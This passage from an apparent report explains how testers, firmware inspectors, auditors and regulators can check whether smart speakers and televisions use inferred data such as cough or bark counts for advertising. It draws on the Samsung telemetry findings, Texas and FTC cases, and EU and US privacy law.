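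(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A speaker that leaks on one night in eleven could therefore pass. A shortcut is to divide three by the number of runs, which gives 10% here.

| Runs without a leak | Highest leak rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Leaks do occur at such rates. Traffic appeared in 9 of 90 antenna tests on TCL equipment, or 10%. Someone who had run only ten of those tests would have had a 35% chance of seeing no traffic and reporting that the opt-out worked. Even on the Samsung television, a single HDMI test would have had a 40% chance of showing no traffic.

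The calculation assumes the runs are independent, which is often false. Thirty runs on one speaker are good evidence about that speaker in that month, but they can't reveal a feature the maker has switched on only for other customers. If the feature is active on 5% of speakers, a tester needs 59 randomly chosen ones for a 95% chance of including at least one with it. Buying them all from the same shop in the same week would be cheaper, but they might all have the same configuration.

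A tester can also mistake chance variation for a leak. One LG television contacted 60 destinations in under an hour. If a tester compares the traffic to each one with tracking on and off, and accepts any difference that chance would produce only 5% of the time, about three destinations will look suspicious even if the setting affects none of them. To avoid this, the tester can choose the destinations in advance, or use the first set of runs only to identify suspicious destinations and then test those again with new runs.

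### Testing what the advertiser seems to know

Traffic tests help little when the speaker is supposed to upload its counts, for example to show the owner a chart. A tester can still look for effects by inventing customers, or personas, that differ only in what the device hears and comparing the advertisements they receive.

Iqbal and colleagues did this with Amazon's Echo speakers in the early 2020s. They created personas for nine interests, such as fashion, pets and health, and had each one use third-party Alexa skills on its subject. They then visited websites as each persona and collected the advertisements and bids. They could read the bids because many websites run part of the ad auction in the visitor's browser. Some bids were as much as 30 times higher than those for a persona that had used no skills.

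That figure is the maximum increase, not a typical one, and both Alexa and Amazon's advertising business have changed a lot since then. A higher bid doesn't show how the advertiser learned of the interest. Developers of Alexa skills receive the requests people make to their skills, so the information could have reached advertisers that way, without Amazon deciding to use what its speakers heard.

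In *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024) tried a more direct method. Privacy laws in some places require companies to give people the data held about them, including labels such as "high income" or an interest in cars. The researchers created new accounts, asked the assistants scripted questions, waited, and requested the data. For one account, they asked only about luxury goods to see whether the company would label the user as rich.

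Over 20 months, the researchers ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries. In 460 of these experiments, a persona spoke to an assistant, with 19 personas for Google Assistant, 7 for Alexa and 5 for Siri. The researchers also created 200 accounts to see what labels appeared before anyone had asked anything.

Google and Amazon labelled their users, but Siri produced no labels. Google sometimes labelled accounts that had never asked a question, and gave different labels when the same questions were asked at different times. On both Google and Amazon, labels took days to appear, and asking questions by voice could lead to a different profile from typing them on the web.

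The odd behaviour is as useful as the main result to anyone planning a similar test. A new account may not be blank, so the tester needs comparison accounts whose devices are exposed to no speech that suggests an interest. A test that lasts one weekend may end before any labels appear. Because the company itself answers the data request, a missing label could mean that the company didn't create the label or that it left the label out of its answer.

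Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues varied the questions and kept the voices as neutral as possible, so their results provide little evidence about inferences from sounds such as coughs, or from a sad tone of voice. A test of those inferences would have to keep the questions the same and vary the sounds.

### Six weeks of recorded coughs

An experiment on the bedroom speaker could use 20 speakers in 10 pairs. Every speaker gets a new account with the same settings, the same stated age and no purchases. Each also needs its own internet connection, because advertising companies often treat devices behind one IP address as one household, so an inference from one speaker could affect the advertisements for another.

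For each pair of speakers, the tester tosses a coin to choose which one is exposed to 41 recorded coughs a night. The tester plays the other speaker 41 sounds of a door closing, at the same volume and the same times. If the second speaker were left in silence, a difference in the advertisements might be due to noise in the bedroom rather than to coughing specifically.

The speaker also has to detect someone asleep before it listens for coughs, so an empty room won't work. It would be hard to find 20 volunteers to sleep next to recorded coughs for weeks. A dummy with a motorised chest that moves a few millimetres, about 15 times a minute, might be enough to trigger the radar. If the morning report shows about 41 coughs on one side of each pair and almost none on the other, the dummy has worked and the test can go ahead.

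The tester keeps all the speakers in quiet for the first week to check whether the accounts already differ. The cough and door noises then run for three weeks, which allows time for an inference about a three-day cough and for labels that are slow to appear. The tester keeps collecting advertisements for two weeks after the noises stop.

Every evening, a script makes the same ordinary requests to each speaker, opens the maker's app, and visits the same websites in a browser signed in to the account. It records every paid suggestion and advertisement, along with any bids it can read, and never clicks on anything. The two speakers in a pair run at the same time, because bids change with the hour and the season. Someone who doesn't know which speaker heard the coughs then marks each advertisement for a product on a list fixed in advance, such as cough syrup, humidifiers and sleep aids.

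Testers should also use a few more accounts to search openly for cough syrup in the maker's shop. If even these accounts don't receive more cough-related advertisements, the test can't detect targeting, and finding none in the main experiment means little.

Because of the coin tosses, each pair is equally likely to lean either way if coughing has no effect, ignoring ties. Ten tosses can fall in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and in 11 of these, nine or more pairs lean towards the coughing speaker. The probability of that result by chance is therefore 11/1,024, or about 1%. It would be strong evidence against the non-use promise, and the maker couldn't explain it by a purchase of throat lozenges, because none of the accounts bought anything.

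Each speaker counts as one result here, however many advertisements it receives. Advertisements on the same account aren't independent, since one label could have influenced them all. For bids, the tester should compare each speaker's median, because one unusually high bid can distort an average.

A result that shows no difference again needs a margin of error. Suppose cough-related products make up 2% of advertisements on both sides, and the difference within a pair typically varies by 3 percentage points. With 10 pairs, the 95% margin is about 2.1 points either way, so the test might miss a doubling of the rate caused by coughing. With 40 pairs, the margin falls to about 1 point. Forty pairs require 80 speakers, 80 internet connections and 80 dummies, which is probably too much for a magazine but not for a regulator.

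### What both tests can miss

Delayed uploads are easy to miss. Anselmi and colleagues recorded for an hour at a time, which is long enough for software that reports every minute but not for a speaker that saves its cough counts for a monthly diagnostic report. A tester should keep recording for weeks after the last cough and include restarts, software updates and a reconnection after several days offline, when a device is likely to send stored data.

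A count can also travel inside ordinary telemetry, where it is hard to detect from outside. *Testing Smart TV Tracking* reports that on a TCL QM8K television, turning ACR consent on or off made no clear difference to the traffic's volume, timing or destinations. The recognition data may have been going to the same servers as everything else, or there may have been none. An owner also can't selectively block data sent this way without breaking other features.

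More runs help little here. If the speaker sends a nightly report whose size typically varies by 500 bytes, and a cough adds one byte, the tester would need about 4 million nights with coughing and as many without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from size alone. If the report always reserves a byte for the cough count, coughing doesn't change its size. To find the count, the tester has to get inside the device and read the report before the speaker encrypts it.

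A test script will miss uploads that depend on rare conditions it never produces. The speaker might upload a count only after a cough has lasted ten days, only when low mood accompanies it, or only once the account is three months old. Testers can first try the conditions they guess an advertiser would care about, but they can't try every combination, and a maker that wanted to cheat could use a condition no sensible tester would think of.

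The advertising experiment also compares only homes with coughing and homes without it, so it can miss a use of the cough counts that affects both groups equally. For example, the maker could train an advertising model on a million owners' cough counts and purchases, then apply it to everyone's purchases alone. The 20 test accounts have bought nothing, so the model would score them all the same and the experiment would find no difference. The maker would still have broken a promise that covers models trained on the counts, but the evidence would be in its training records, which outside testers can't see.

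## Inspecting firmware and hardware

By reading a device's firmware, the software stored in it, an inspector can find some of what an outside test misses, such as an upload that starts only after ten days of coughing. Makers rarely provide the firmware, but an inspector can sometimes download an update file from the maker's website and unpack it. Otherwise, the inspector has to copy the memory chip's contents or find a security flaw that gives root access (full control of the operating system). A decompiler then translates the program into rough source code. The programmers' comments are gone, but the names of events and servers often remain because the software uses them.

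### Where to look first

A television or speaker can contain hundreds of programs, so the order of work matters.

1. Start with permissions and network code. List the programs that can use the microphone or radar, the programs that can use the internet, and the channels between them. If the cough counter can reach only the program that draws the morning report, there is little else to read.
2. Find every program that reads the classifier's output. Any advertising software among them needs a close look.
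3. Check what the device writes to storage. Copy the storage, play 41 coughs overnight, copy it again and compare. The count may turn up in a log as well as in the inference store. It may also be waiting to leave: according to Infobae's *Samsung, LG y Amazon responden al rastreo de usuarios en TV* (2026), Amazon and Google acknowledge that some diagnostic data stays on a device until its internet connection returns.
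4. Read the telemetry just before the device encrypts it, field by field.

In the telemetry, the identifier matters as much as the count. Suppose the speaker prepares this record:

```
event       = SLEEP_SUMMARY
cough_count = 41
device_id   = 5c19e0
ad_id       = a83f27
```

The last line of this record lets any server that holds the advertising profile for a83f27 add the cough count to that profile, though the record doesn't prove that a server does so. Without that line, the record would look like ordinary product statistics.

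Firmware often contains unfinished features and code meant for other models, so a function that uploads cough counts shows only a capability. To show that the speaker uses the function, the inspector has to play coughs and capture the upload.

### The Samsung television that counted barks

In October 2026, a reverse engineer known as log4j grew suspicious of the advertisements on a 2025 Samsung television, gained root access and began posting findings on X. Sharma's *No mic?* gives the most detailed account of the findings about sound. The telemetry code includes counters for barking dogs and crying babies, under an event called EV201/SOUNDSENSOR_ON. It also has fields for the camera's state and how long it has been streaming. According to log4j, the television sends this data to one of Samsung's cloud servers.

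Samsung had advertised the detection. Bradbury (2026) explains in *Samsung TVs without mics may listen through soundbars, researcher says* that the company's Pet Care and Family Care features use on-device AI to recognise barking or crying and alert the owner. According to Sharma, Samsung didn't spell out that the television also reports the counts.

TechRadar's *A hacker claims Samsung's smart TV software is doing secret reporting* offers the innocent explanation that companies routinely count how often people use a feature. Samsung is discontinuing Family Care after 18 months because of low use and false alarms, some set off by babies crying on screen. Samsung must have measured use somehow to know that it was low, so the explanation is plausible, but it only explains why Samsung might want the counts. The same counter could also help find homes with a new baby, which advertisers pay well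 to reach.

The published evidence also doesn't show an upload. Sood (2026) points out in *Researcher raises alarming privacy concerns about Samsung TVs, even those without mics* that the screenshots don't show whether the events reached Samsung, what data went with them or how long Samsung would keep it. According to Sharma, log4j writes in the notes that the counters don't prove the television ever showed an alert, and that their full lifecycle is still untraced.

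log4j also reported that a television without a microphone looks for one in a connected soundbar or Bluetooth device. TechRadar replies that finding a microphone isn't the same as using it, and that karaoke or video-calling apps might need the information.

Another engineer, ngxson of the AI company Hugging Face, tested when a Samsung television uses its microphone. Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* reports that the microphone opened for five seconds, then stayed off for several hours. But ngxson had already rooted the television and disabled several settings, so an unmodified one might behave differently. A bark detector would have to listen for much longer than five seconds, so sound detection was probably off. The test is therefore weak evidence of how a television behaves with Pet Care switched on.

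| Finding | What it shows | What an inspector would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Bark and cry counters in the telemetry code | The software can count these events and prepare a report | The report itself, from an unmodified television that has just heard a bark |
| A search for microphones in other devices | The television can find them | A recording made through one when no app needs it |
| A microphone open for five seconds | One modified television used its microphone briefly | Which program opened it, and what that program kept |
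| An advertising identifier elsewhere in the software | The television can take part in targeted advertising | The identifier in the same report as the counts, and evidence of what the server does with them |

log4j further claims that Samsung shares data with more than 400 partners, according to Cybernews' *Samsung accused of spying on users and then sharing data*. Even if that number is right, it doesn't show that the bark counts are among the data shared.

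### Samsung's reply and a later leak

Samsung answered broader questions from The Verge in November. According to Infobae, the company said that its televisions do not listen to or record private conversations, and that the built-in microphone listens locally for the wake word and ignores all other sounds. A television with Pet Care switched on can't ignore all other sounds, because it has to detect barking, so Samsung was probably describing only its voice assistant. The answer doesn't mention the counters. TechRadar and Cybernews had also asked Samsung about log4j's findings, but their articles include no reply.

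Samsung told The Verge that its televisions don't capture or store screenshots or video recordings. But *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* points out that the company's Taiwanese privacy policy says a television "transfers video snippets or TV tuner information" to identify programmes. "Snippets" might be a loose word for fingerprints. The firmware code that prepares the upload would show whether it contains pictures.

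On the server side, Cybernews' later report *Your smart TV is watching* describes 220 MB of files that a ransomware gang says it stole from Samsung. They include about 150,000 television viewing events from 2024, with times and ZIP codes but not what anyone watched. They also include about 99,100 records from 2021 linked to training advertising models. Samsung had not commented. If the files are genuine, they are evidence that Samsung collects viewing data and has trained advertising models. But both sets of records predate log4j's 2025 television, so they can't contain its bark counts.

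Tabletowo's *Znany producent TV na celowniku. Chodzi o prywatność* reports that the owner of a Hisense television decrypted its traffic and found that every 2.7 seconds it reduces one second of sound to a 72-bit fingerprint. It does this for HDMI sources too. The fingerprints, which total only about 12 KB an hour, go to Nexxen, an advertising company, with a fixed device identifier. Switching off personalised advertisements didn't stop them, but withdrawing consent to a separate viewing service did. An inspector can infer the purpose of data much more easily when it goes to an advertising company than when it goes to the maker's general-purpose server.

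### Open firmware and home hubs

An inspector doesn't need to find a security flaw to read open firmware. For example, Home Assistant Voice Preview Edition, a small voice assistant launched in December 2024 for use with the Home Assistant hub, runs ESPHome. Owners can read, change, compile and install this open-source firmware themselves.

An owner who installs a home-made build doesn't have to trust that the factory's program matches the published code. Anyone who prefers the factory's version needs a reproducible build to check that it matches. The owner can also postpone an update until somebody has examined it, though this delays security fixes. Owners of ordinary televisions have less control. According to Cybernews, log4j found a program called "rmdemon" that lets Samsung's support staff access a television for temporary diagnostics.

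The Open Home Foundation, the non-profit behind both projects, wants devices to store and process data in the home wherever feasible and to offer local controls that other software can use (*Privacy in the smart home*, 2025). A maker could add cloud features, but only if the owner switches each one on and can switch it off without losing the others. The foundation says such control "greatly strengthens—but does not ensure" privacy.

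That caution is justified because, as the foundation notes, a smart home combines data from areas of life that might otherwise stay separate. A Home Assistant hub could hold cough counts, door openings and television use in one place, and community-written add-ons usually have broad access to the hub. Owners can also choose to send speech out of the home to a cloud service that turns it into text. Because the code is open, owners can find these routes, but someone still has to block them.

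Parts of an open device also remain closed. The voice assistant's Wi-Fi chip depends on software that the chip's manufacturer supplies only in compiled form. An inspector can't easily read that software but can record what the chip transmits. Anyone can download the wake-word model's weights, the numbers set during training, but reading them won't reveal every sound the model reacts to.

The open code around a model can limit the harm from labels hidden inside it. If the model outputs a single number and the code only checks whether it is high enough to start recording, there is almost no way for a hidden cough label to reach the rest of the system. A large speech model that outputs free text gives an inspector much less assurance, because the text could contain anything.

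### Switches, lights and missing radios

A software mute tells a program to ignore the microphone, so a bug, an update or an intruder can undo it. A switch that cuts the microphone's power works whatever the software does. An owner with some electronics experience can open the case and confirm with a voltmeter that no power reaches the microphone. Some devices use a button and an electronic circuit instead of a sliding switch, which can be just as safe if software can't reset the circuit, but checking that requires a circuit diagram.

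On the bedroom speaker, the switch would also stop the cough counter, but it wouldn't affect the radar unless the maker connected both sensors to it. It also doesn't affect other microphones in the room. Some owners of LG televisions opened them to remove the microphone, according to Cybernews. If log4j is right about Samsung's search for connected microphones, owners of Samsung televisions would have to consider the soundbar too.

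An indicator light is trustworthy only if it shares the sensor's power supply. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University showed in 2013 that some older MacBooks could film with the camera light off. Apple had wired the light to turn off when a signal put the image sensor on standby, and the researchers reprogrammed the camera so that the sensor kept running despite the signal. Even a properly wired light is less useful for a bedroom microphone than for a camera, because the microphone is on all night and its light would be too, whether the speaker was counting coughs or recording conversations.

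The simplest hardware protection is to leave out the network radio. A bedside cough counter with a screen and no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile connection can't upload anything on its own. The maker could still program it to recommend the company's cough drops, but would never learn whether the recommendation worked. The owner gives up phone sync and has to install updates by cable or memory card.

Buyers can partly check a device's hardware before buying it. Radio-transmitting devices sold in the United States generally need an identification number from the Federal Communications Commission, whose public files often include photographs of the circuit board. A specification sheet is weaker evidence because it can omit components. In 2019, owners of Google's Nest Guard alarm hub learned that it contained a microphone when Google announced a voice feature for it. Google said it had left the microphone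 off the specifications by mistake and that the microphone had not been on.

### What a Matter certificate proves

Buyers may also see the logo of Matter, a standard that lets smart-home products from different makers work together. Matter has its own form of device attestation. When an owner adds a new speaker to a Matter system, the phone or hub performs three checks:

1. The speaker presents a certificate, installed at the factory, that identifies its maker and model. The hub traces the certificate's signatures back to an authority it trusts.
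2. The hub sends a random number, and the speaker signs it with a secret key. This shows that the speaker holds the key belonging to the certificate, not just a copy of the certificate.
3. The speaker presents a declaration that the product has passed certification. The hub checks that the Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group behind Matter, signed it, and that it matches the maker and model.

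Together, these checks show that the speaker is a genuine unit of a certified product. The certification tests cover whether it follows the Matter standard, for example by responding correctly to a command, but not whether its maker uses cough counts to advertise cough syrup. Matter allows the speaker to include information about its firmware in the signed message but doesn't require it. Attestation of remote servers is different because its main purpose is to provide a measurement of the running software.

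Matter can improve privacy because its commands can travel entirely within the home, so a device may work without its maker's cloud. But the maker can add a separate internet connection that Matter doesn't govern. Attestation can also make open firmware harder to use, because a home-made build normally lacks the factory's secret key. A hub may then warn the owner or refuse to add the device, even if its code is easier to inspect than that of any other device in the home.

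### Who will read the code?

Few owners will ever read firmware, but one person who finds something in it can inform everyone who owns the same model. However, publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone competent has examined it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used OpenSSL encryption software, was in published code for about two years before anyone reported it.

Widely reported findings still need checking. Tom's Hardware ran a headline saying that Samsung's televisions record audio and screenshots "for ads", which goes well beyond the evidence about the sound counters. log4j was more careful and, according to SlashGear's *Your Samsung Smart TV Could Be Using Other Connected Devices To Spy*, acknowledged that the findings need independent verification. A maker can help by paying for a review and publishing which version the reviewers read. The Open Home Foundation proposes a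 privacy label with a QR code, so that buyers can see what has changed since a firmware update.

Locks and laws discourage researchers from inspecting devices. Many devices encrypt their firmware and run only software that the maker has signed. US copyright law generally forbids breaking such locks. An exemption covers good-faith security research, but officials have to renew it every three years, and it doesn't allow researchers to distribute tools for breaking the locks. OpenAI also banned log4j's account for cyber abuse, although log4j says it was used only for reverse engineering on a local machine.

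Without the locks, a burglar or an abusive partner could install spyware on the speaker. A maker can allow inspection without making that easy. It could require the owner to open the case and press a button inside, and have the speaker erase all stored counts before unlocking and show a permanent notice that it is running modified software. The maker can also promise in writing not to sue researchers who act in good faith.

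The objection that published code may not be the code that runs is harder to answer for devices that accept only the maker's builds. Many makers publish part of their firmware because open-source licences require it, but that part may be the operating system's core and have nothing to do with coughs. Even a complete and reproducible program can leave the important decision to a server:

```
if server_setting("share_cough_counts"):
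    upload(cough_count)
```

An inspector who reads this code in March, when the setting is off, can correctly report that the speaker uploads nothing. The maker can then turn the setting on in April without changing the published code. A maker that wants its firmware to support the promise should remove such switches from any code that handles inferences, so that changing how they are handled requires a new version that others can examine.

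## Auditing the company and holding it to the promise over time

An auditor inside the company can look up whether a remote setting such as share_cough_counts is on, when it last changed and who changed it. The auditor can also follow a cough count after it reaches the maker's servers, which no outside tester can do. But a company with an advertising business may have thousands of database tables, so the auditor needs to know where to look.

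### What to check from inside

Auditors should start with the advertising system and work backwards. Suppose an advertising model has 4,000 input features, 10 of which come from the bedroom speaker's sleep data. An auditor who examines 60 features at random will miss all 10 about 86% of the time. The auditor should instead use the company's record of data lineage, a map like the one Grok built, to trace every feature to its origin, and examine by hand any feature that can't be traced all the way back.

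Auditors need to trace where data came from, because they can't always tell by reading it. In the files that a ransomware gang says it took from Samsung, the records linked to training advertising models are mostly embeddings, according to Pplware's *Smart TVs Samsung*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent something, and a person can't tell from the numbers whether they came from a viewing history or the sound of a barking dog.

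The auditor can also run a much better version of the paired test. Outsiders need many speakers and several weeks because advertising auctions involve chance, but the auditor can record one day's advertisement requests and replay them through a copy of the system, once with the real sleep data and once without it, using the same random numbers both times. If any advertisement or price changes, the system uses the sleep data. Like the outside test, the replay doesn't detect models already trained on cough counts, so the auditor has to read the training records too.

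To find forgotten copies, the auditor can invent 50 households, give each a distinctive cough count such as 7,313, and search for those numbers in logs, backups and customer-support tools. The auditor also invents 50 households with no coughs. If advertising lists contain many more of the coughing households than the others, someone has passed on the inference without the number. The auditor then asks the company to delete half the households, waits until the promised deadline, and searches again, including in a restored backup.

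Access logs record which programs and employees read the sleep tables. The auditor should compare them with the list of approved users and take the logs from an account that the sleep team's administrators can't edit. The auditor should also read sales presentations and price lists, because a company that sells an audience has to describe it to buyers. i24NEWS reports that Gamers Nexus found executives of LG's advertising subsidiary telling advertisers "We own the glass".

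### Who chooses the auditor

| | Certification report | Assessor under a regulator's order | Merger trustee or court-appointed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | The company | Usually the company |
| Who approves the auditor | The company | The regulator | The regulator or the court |
| What the auditor samples | Controls within a scope the company chose | Evidence about the privacy programme that the order requires | Whatever bears on the order, often with access to staff and records |
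| What the public sees | A certificate or summary, while the full report usually goes to customers in confidence | Usually nothing, or a redacted copy after a public-records request | A monitor's court filings, unless sealed, but rarely a merger trustee's reports |

Since the company nearly always pays the auditor, it matters more who can dismiss the auditor and who sets the audit's scope. The trustee who checks Google's promises about Fitbit data has the strongest position of the three, because the European Commission decides both.

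Assessors can miss a great deal. PwC, which assessed Facebook's privacy programme under an FTC order, concluded that the controls worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about millions of its users. A company can pass an assessment of whether it follows its own procedures even if those procedures don't stop data from leaving.

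A speaker maker that voluntarily hires an auditor can use the best parts of the other arrangements. It can let the auditor choose the samples, agree to publish the scope, the software version and every failed check, and promise to announce it if the auditor leaves early.

### The law behind the promise

An auditor who finds cough counts in the advertising system needs a law under which the company can be held liable. In the European Union, that is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5(1)(b) contains the purpose limitation rule, and Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging whether a further use is compatible with the original purpose. Article 9 forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, and for advertising the only realistic exception is the person's explicit consent.

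The Court of Justice of the European Union has read Article 9 broadly. In 2024 it held that an online order for medicine sold only in pharmacies is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer might be buying it for someone else. A label such as "someone here has had a cough for three days" is at least as informative about health.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveals something sensitive, which might have excluded many inferences. The published proposal dropped that limit but kept a narrower definition of personal data, under which the same record could be personal data for one company but not for another that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. An advertising company that receives cough labels tied to random ID numbers might argue that the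 labels aren't personal data under that definition.

The United States has no general equivalent. The FTC Act forbids deceptive practices, meaning claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. In 2023 it ordered BetterHelp, an online counselling service, to pay $7.8 million, alleging that the company had promised to keep health data private and then shared it with Facebook and others for advertising. But the law depends largely on what the company said, so it is harder to use against a maker that promises little. This is another reason to want a precise promise on the box.

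Some states go further:

- Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in 2024, expressly covers health information that software infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect more than a requested service requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell the data. Individuals can sue.
- Maryland's privacy law took effect in October 2025 and applies to data processing from April 2026. It bans the sale of sensitive data, including health data.
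- California used its purpose limitation rule in July 2025 against Healthline, a health website that it accused of sharing article titles suggesting a diagnosis with advertisers. Healthline paid $1.55 million.
- New York's legislature passed a health privacy bill in January 2025, but the governor vetoed it that December.

### May the speaker advertise cough medicine?

Suppose the maker collected cough counts "to help you understand your sleep" and now wants to use them to choose advertisements for cough medicine. The five factors in Article 6(4) apply like this:

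| Factor | The maker's position |
|---|---|
| The link between the two purposes | Weak. Both concern coughing, but one informs the owner and the other earns money from a third party |
| The context, including the relationship with the customer | Weak. People who put a sleep tracker by the bed don't expect it to look for customers |
| The nature of the data | Very weak. It concerns health |
| The consequences for the person | Weak. A visitor may hear the advertisement, and a click may disclose the cough to the advertiser |
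| Safeguards such as encryption | Somewhat better, but the advertisement still has to reach the home with the cough |

The use is almost certainly incompatible. Even if every factor favored the maker, it would still need explicit consent under Article 9. It could ask the owner for consent, but the person coughing may be someone else in the bed.

American law restricts the maker less. Loeb & Loeb recommend asking whether the company disclosed the purpose when it collected the data, whether the purposes are related, and whether the average customer would be surprised. They think a company has an arguable case for marketing its own related services if it disclosed this from the start, and they read California's regulators as wanting to preserve some such marketing. In their case study, the maker of a fitness tracker might offer personal coaching or dietary advice. By the same reasoning, the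 speaker's maker could perhaps use cough counts to sell its own sleep-coaching plan. Using them to advertise another company's cough syrup would be much harder to justify, and would probably require express consent under Loeb & Loeb's test.

So a maker can follow the law and still do some of the selling that the non-use promise forbids.

Camera glasses have made the question of other people in the room more pressing. On 13 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a statement on them. According to *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026), the statement makes the companies that build the glasses and run their AI responsible for informing bystanders. The Board also warns that consent from non-users is hard to obtain and that many people don't notice the recording lights. It describes the statement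 as preliminary reflections, which aren't binding, and the statement concerns glasses rather than speakers. But a user's sleeping partner is in much the same position as a passer-by, and can't notice a light.

### Television makers and the regulators

The first big American case about televisions was against Vizio, which agreed in 2017 to pay $2.2 million, or 20 cents per television, over software that had collected viewing data from 11 million sets. The FTC and New Jersey alleged that Vizio recorded what was on the screen second by second, helped others attach details such as age and income, and sold the results for advertising. The only setting that controlled this was called "Smart Interactivity". Reynolds, Glist and McMeley (2017) note in *Full Summary of the VIZIO Complaint and Stipulated Order* that Vizio also allegedly installed the tracking software remotely on televisions it had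 already sold, so a test before purchase could have missed it.

Vizio admitted nothing, but the order required it to explain the collection separately from its privacy policy, obtain express consent, and delete data from before March 2016 unless the customer agreed to let it keep the data. The company also needs an assessment every two years for 20 years by an FTC-approved independent assessor, according to Winston & Strawn's *VIZIO Settles FTC and New Jersey AG Smart TV Tracking Charges*. That assessor can examine the servers, so it could investigate the Northeastern team's finding that opting out didn't reduce a Vizio television's traffic.

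The next large effort came from Texas. On 15 December 2025, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL under the Texas law against deceptive trade practices, accusing them of recording what people watched without consent and selling the information. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025) covers all five suits. Judges refused emergency orders against LG and TCL, as Bloomberg Law's *LG, TCL Get Early Wins in Paxton’s Illegal TV Spying Litigation* (2025) reported, but a court granted one against Hisense. Another court issued one against Samsung and withdrew it a day later. Texas dropped its claims against LG on 23 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Defeats Texas TV Spying Claims After Paxton Withdraws* (2025), but the two sides had reached a settlement by May.

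Samsung had settled first, and the judge signed Collin County District Court's *Agreed Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) on 27 February. Starting 180 days later, Samsung may not collect or use Texans' viewing data without express consent, and it must ask again whenever it materially changes the terms. Sets from the 2026 model year onward must show the consent request on its own screen, separate from the privacy notice. The judgment also covers anything derived from the viewing data, and it still applies after a change of owner.

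The Samsung agreement is milder than the Vizio order, though. Samsung pays nothing, deletes nothing, has no assessor and admits no wrongdoing, and the terms expire after five years. They also apply only to data from automatic content recognition, so they wouldn't cover counts of barking dogs or crying babies, like the ones in the telemetry code that log4j found. FOX 26 Houston's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'* (2026) notes that the agreement doesn't ban the tracking, and quotes Samsung's position that its earlier notices already complied with Texas law.

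LG's settlement, announced on 11 May 2026, is similar. Lon.TV's *Ken Paxton's Texas Settlement on LG TV Spying* criticises it for requiring the conspicuous pop-up only on models from 2027 onward and for leaving out monitors. Lon.TV also found that refusing LG's current agreements can stop apps such as YouTube from opening, which the settlement doesn't clearly address. Consent is less meaningful if refusing it disables the television's main functions. The cases against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still pending in May, according to National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026).

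Former FTC technologist Aaron Alva explained in IAPP's *Automated content recognition technology takes privacy enforcement spotlight* that makers can comply with a state's emergency order by identifying televisions from their IP addresses and turning off collection remotely. A maker can therefore turn collection off in Texas and on in Ohio, so auditors may learn little about televisions in one state by testing those in another.

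LG faces two newer actions abroad. In Portugal, Citizens Voice wants several televisions taken off sale and others updated, according to TechRadar's *LG faces legal action over alleged smart TV spying* of 6 November 2026. In Quebec, a man who bought a used LG television has asked a court to authorise a class action. His complaints, according to Droit-inc's *Action collective contre LG* (2026), include that LG preselects consent to everything, expects the owner to consent for the rest of the household, and doesn't apply a withdrawal of consent to data it already has. These are allegations, and LG denies the claims about spying. Court-ordered disclosure could answer questions about LG's servers that traffic tests can't.

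### Labels that contradict the policy

Court cases take years, and a buyer in a shop has only the maker's own privacy summary to go by. In Apple's App Store, this summary is a privacy label that the developer fills in for each app. Help Net Security's *Apple privacy labels often don’t match what Chinese smart home apps do* reports on a study that compared the labels of 49 smart-home apps in mainland China with the apps' privacy policies and screens.

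| What the label declares | Apps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| No data used to track the user | 26 | Policies that disclose other companies' monitoring and analytics software |
| No data linked to the user | 23 | Registration with a phone number |
| No data collected at all | 6 | Policies that disclose both collection and sharing |

The last two rows are the most damaging, since all 49 apps required a phone number. The first row is less clear-cut, because Apple defines tracking as combining an app's data with other companies' data for advertising, or giving it to data brokers, and analytics software doesn't necessarily do either.

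The researchers compared documents with screens and found that four of the apps promised controls over personalised or marketing content, but their settings had no such controls. None had any protection for visitors. The comparison doesn't show what the apps actually sent, but anyone judging the bedroom speaker can do this kind of check in an afternoon.

### How Amazon ended local voice processing

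A promise can also be true when someone buys a device and stop being true later. Some Echo owners had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which processed the audio of their requests on the device. Amazon withdrew the setting on 28 March 2025.

The setting worked only in the United States and only in English. Press reports, including SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, name three models that supported it: the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. Amazon's help text, quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, names the larger fourth-generation Echo instead of the Dot. It lists the Dot among the devices that could use the setting if one of its three models was on the same network.

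The setting kept most recordings at home, but the Echo still sent Amazon a text transcript of each request, according to TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices*. The device also sent audio when the owner made a call, sent a message or announcement, taught Alexa to recognise a voice, or turned on Alexa Guard, which listens for sounds such as breaking glass.

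Amazon told customers by email that Alexa's new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud, and it also said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used the setting. That figure is weak evidence that people didn't want the setting, because most customers owned a device that couldn't use it, and critics told CGTN (2025) that Amazon had buried it in menus. The technical reason is more persuasive, since a large language model won't fit in an Echo, but it doesn't explain why an owner who didn't want the new features had to give up local processing of a request to turn on the lights. Maintaining two systems costs money, and Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option, will send your Echo voice recordings* (2025) mentions that Alexa had been losing money.

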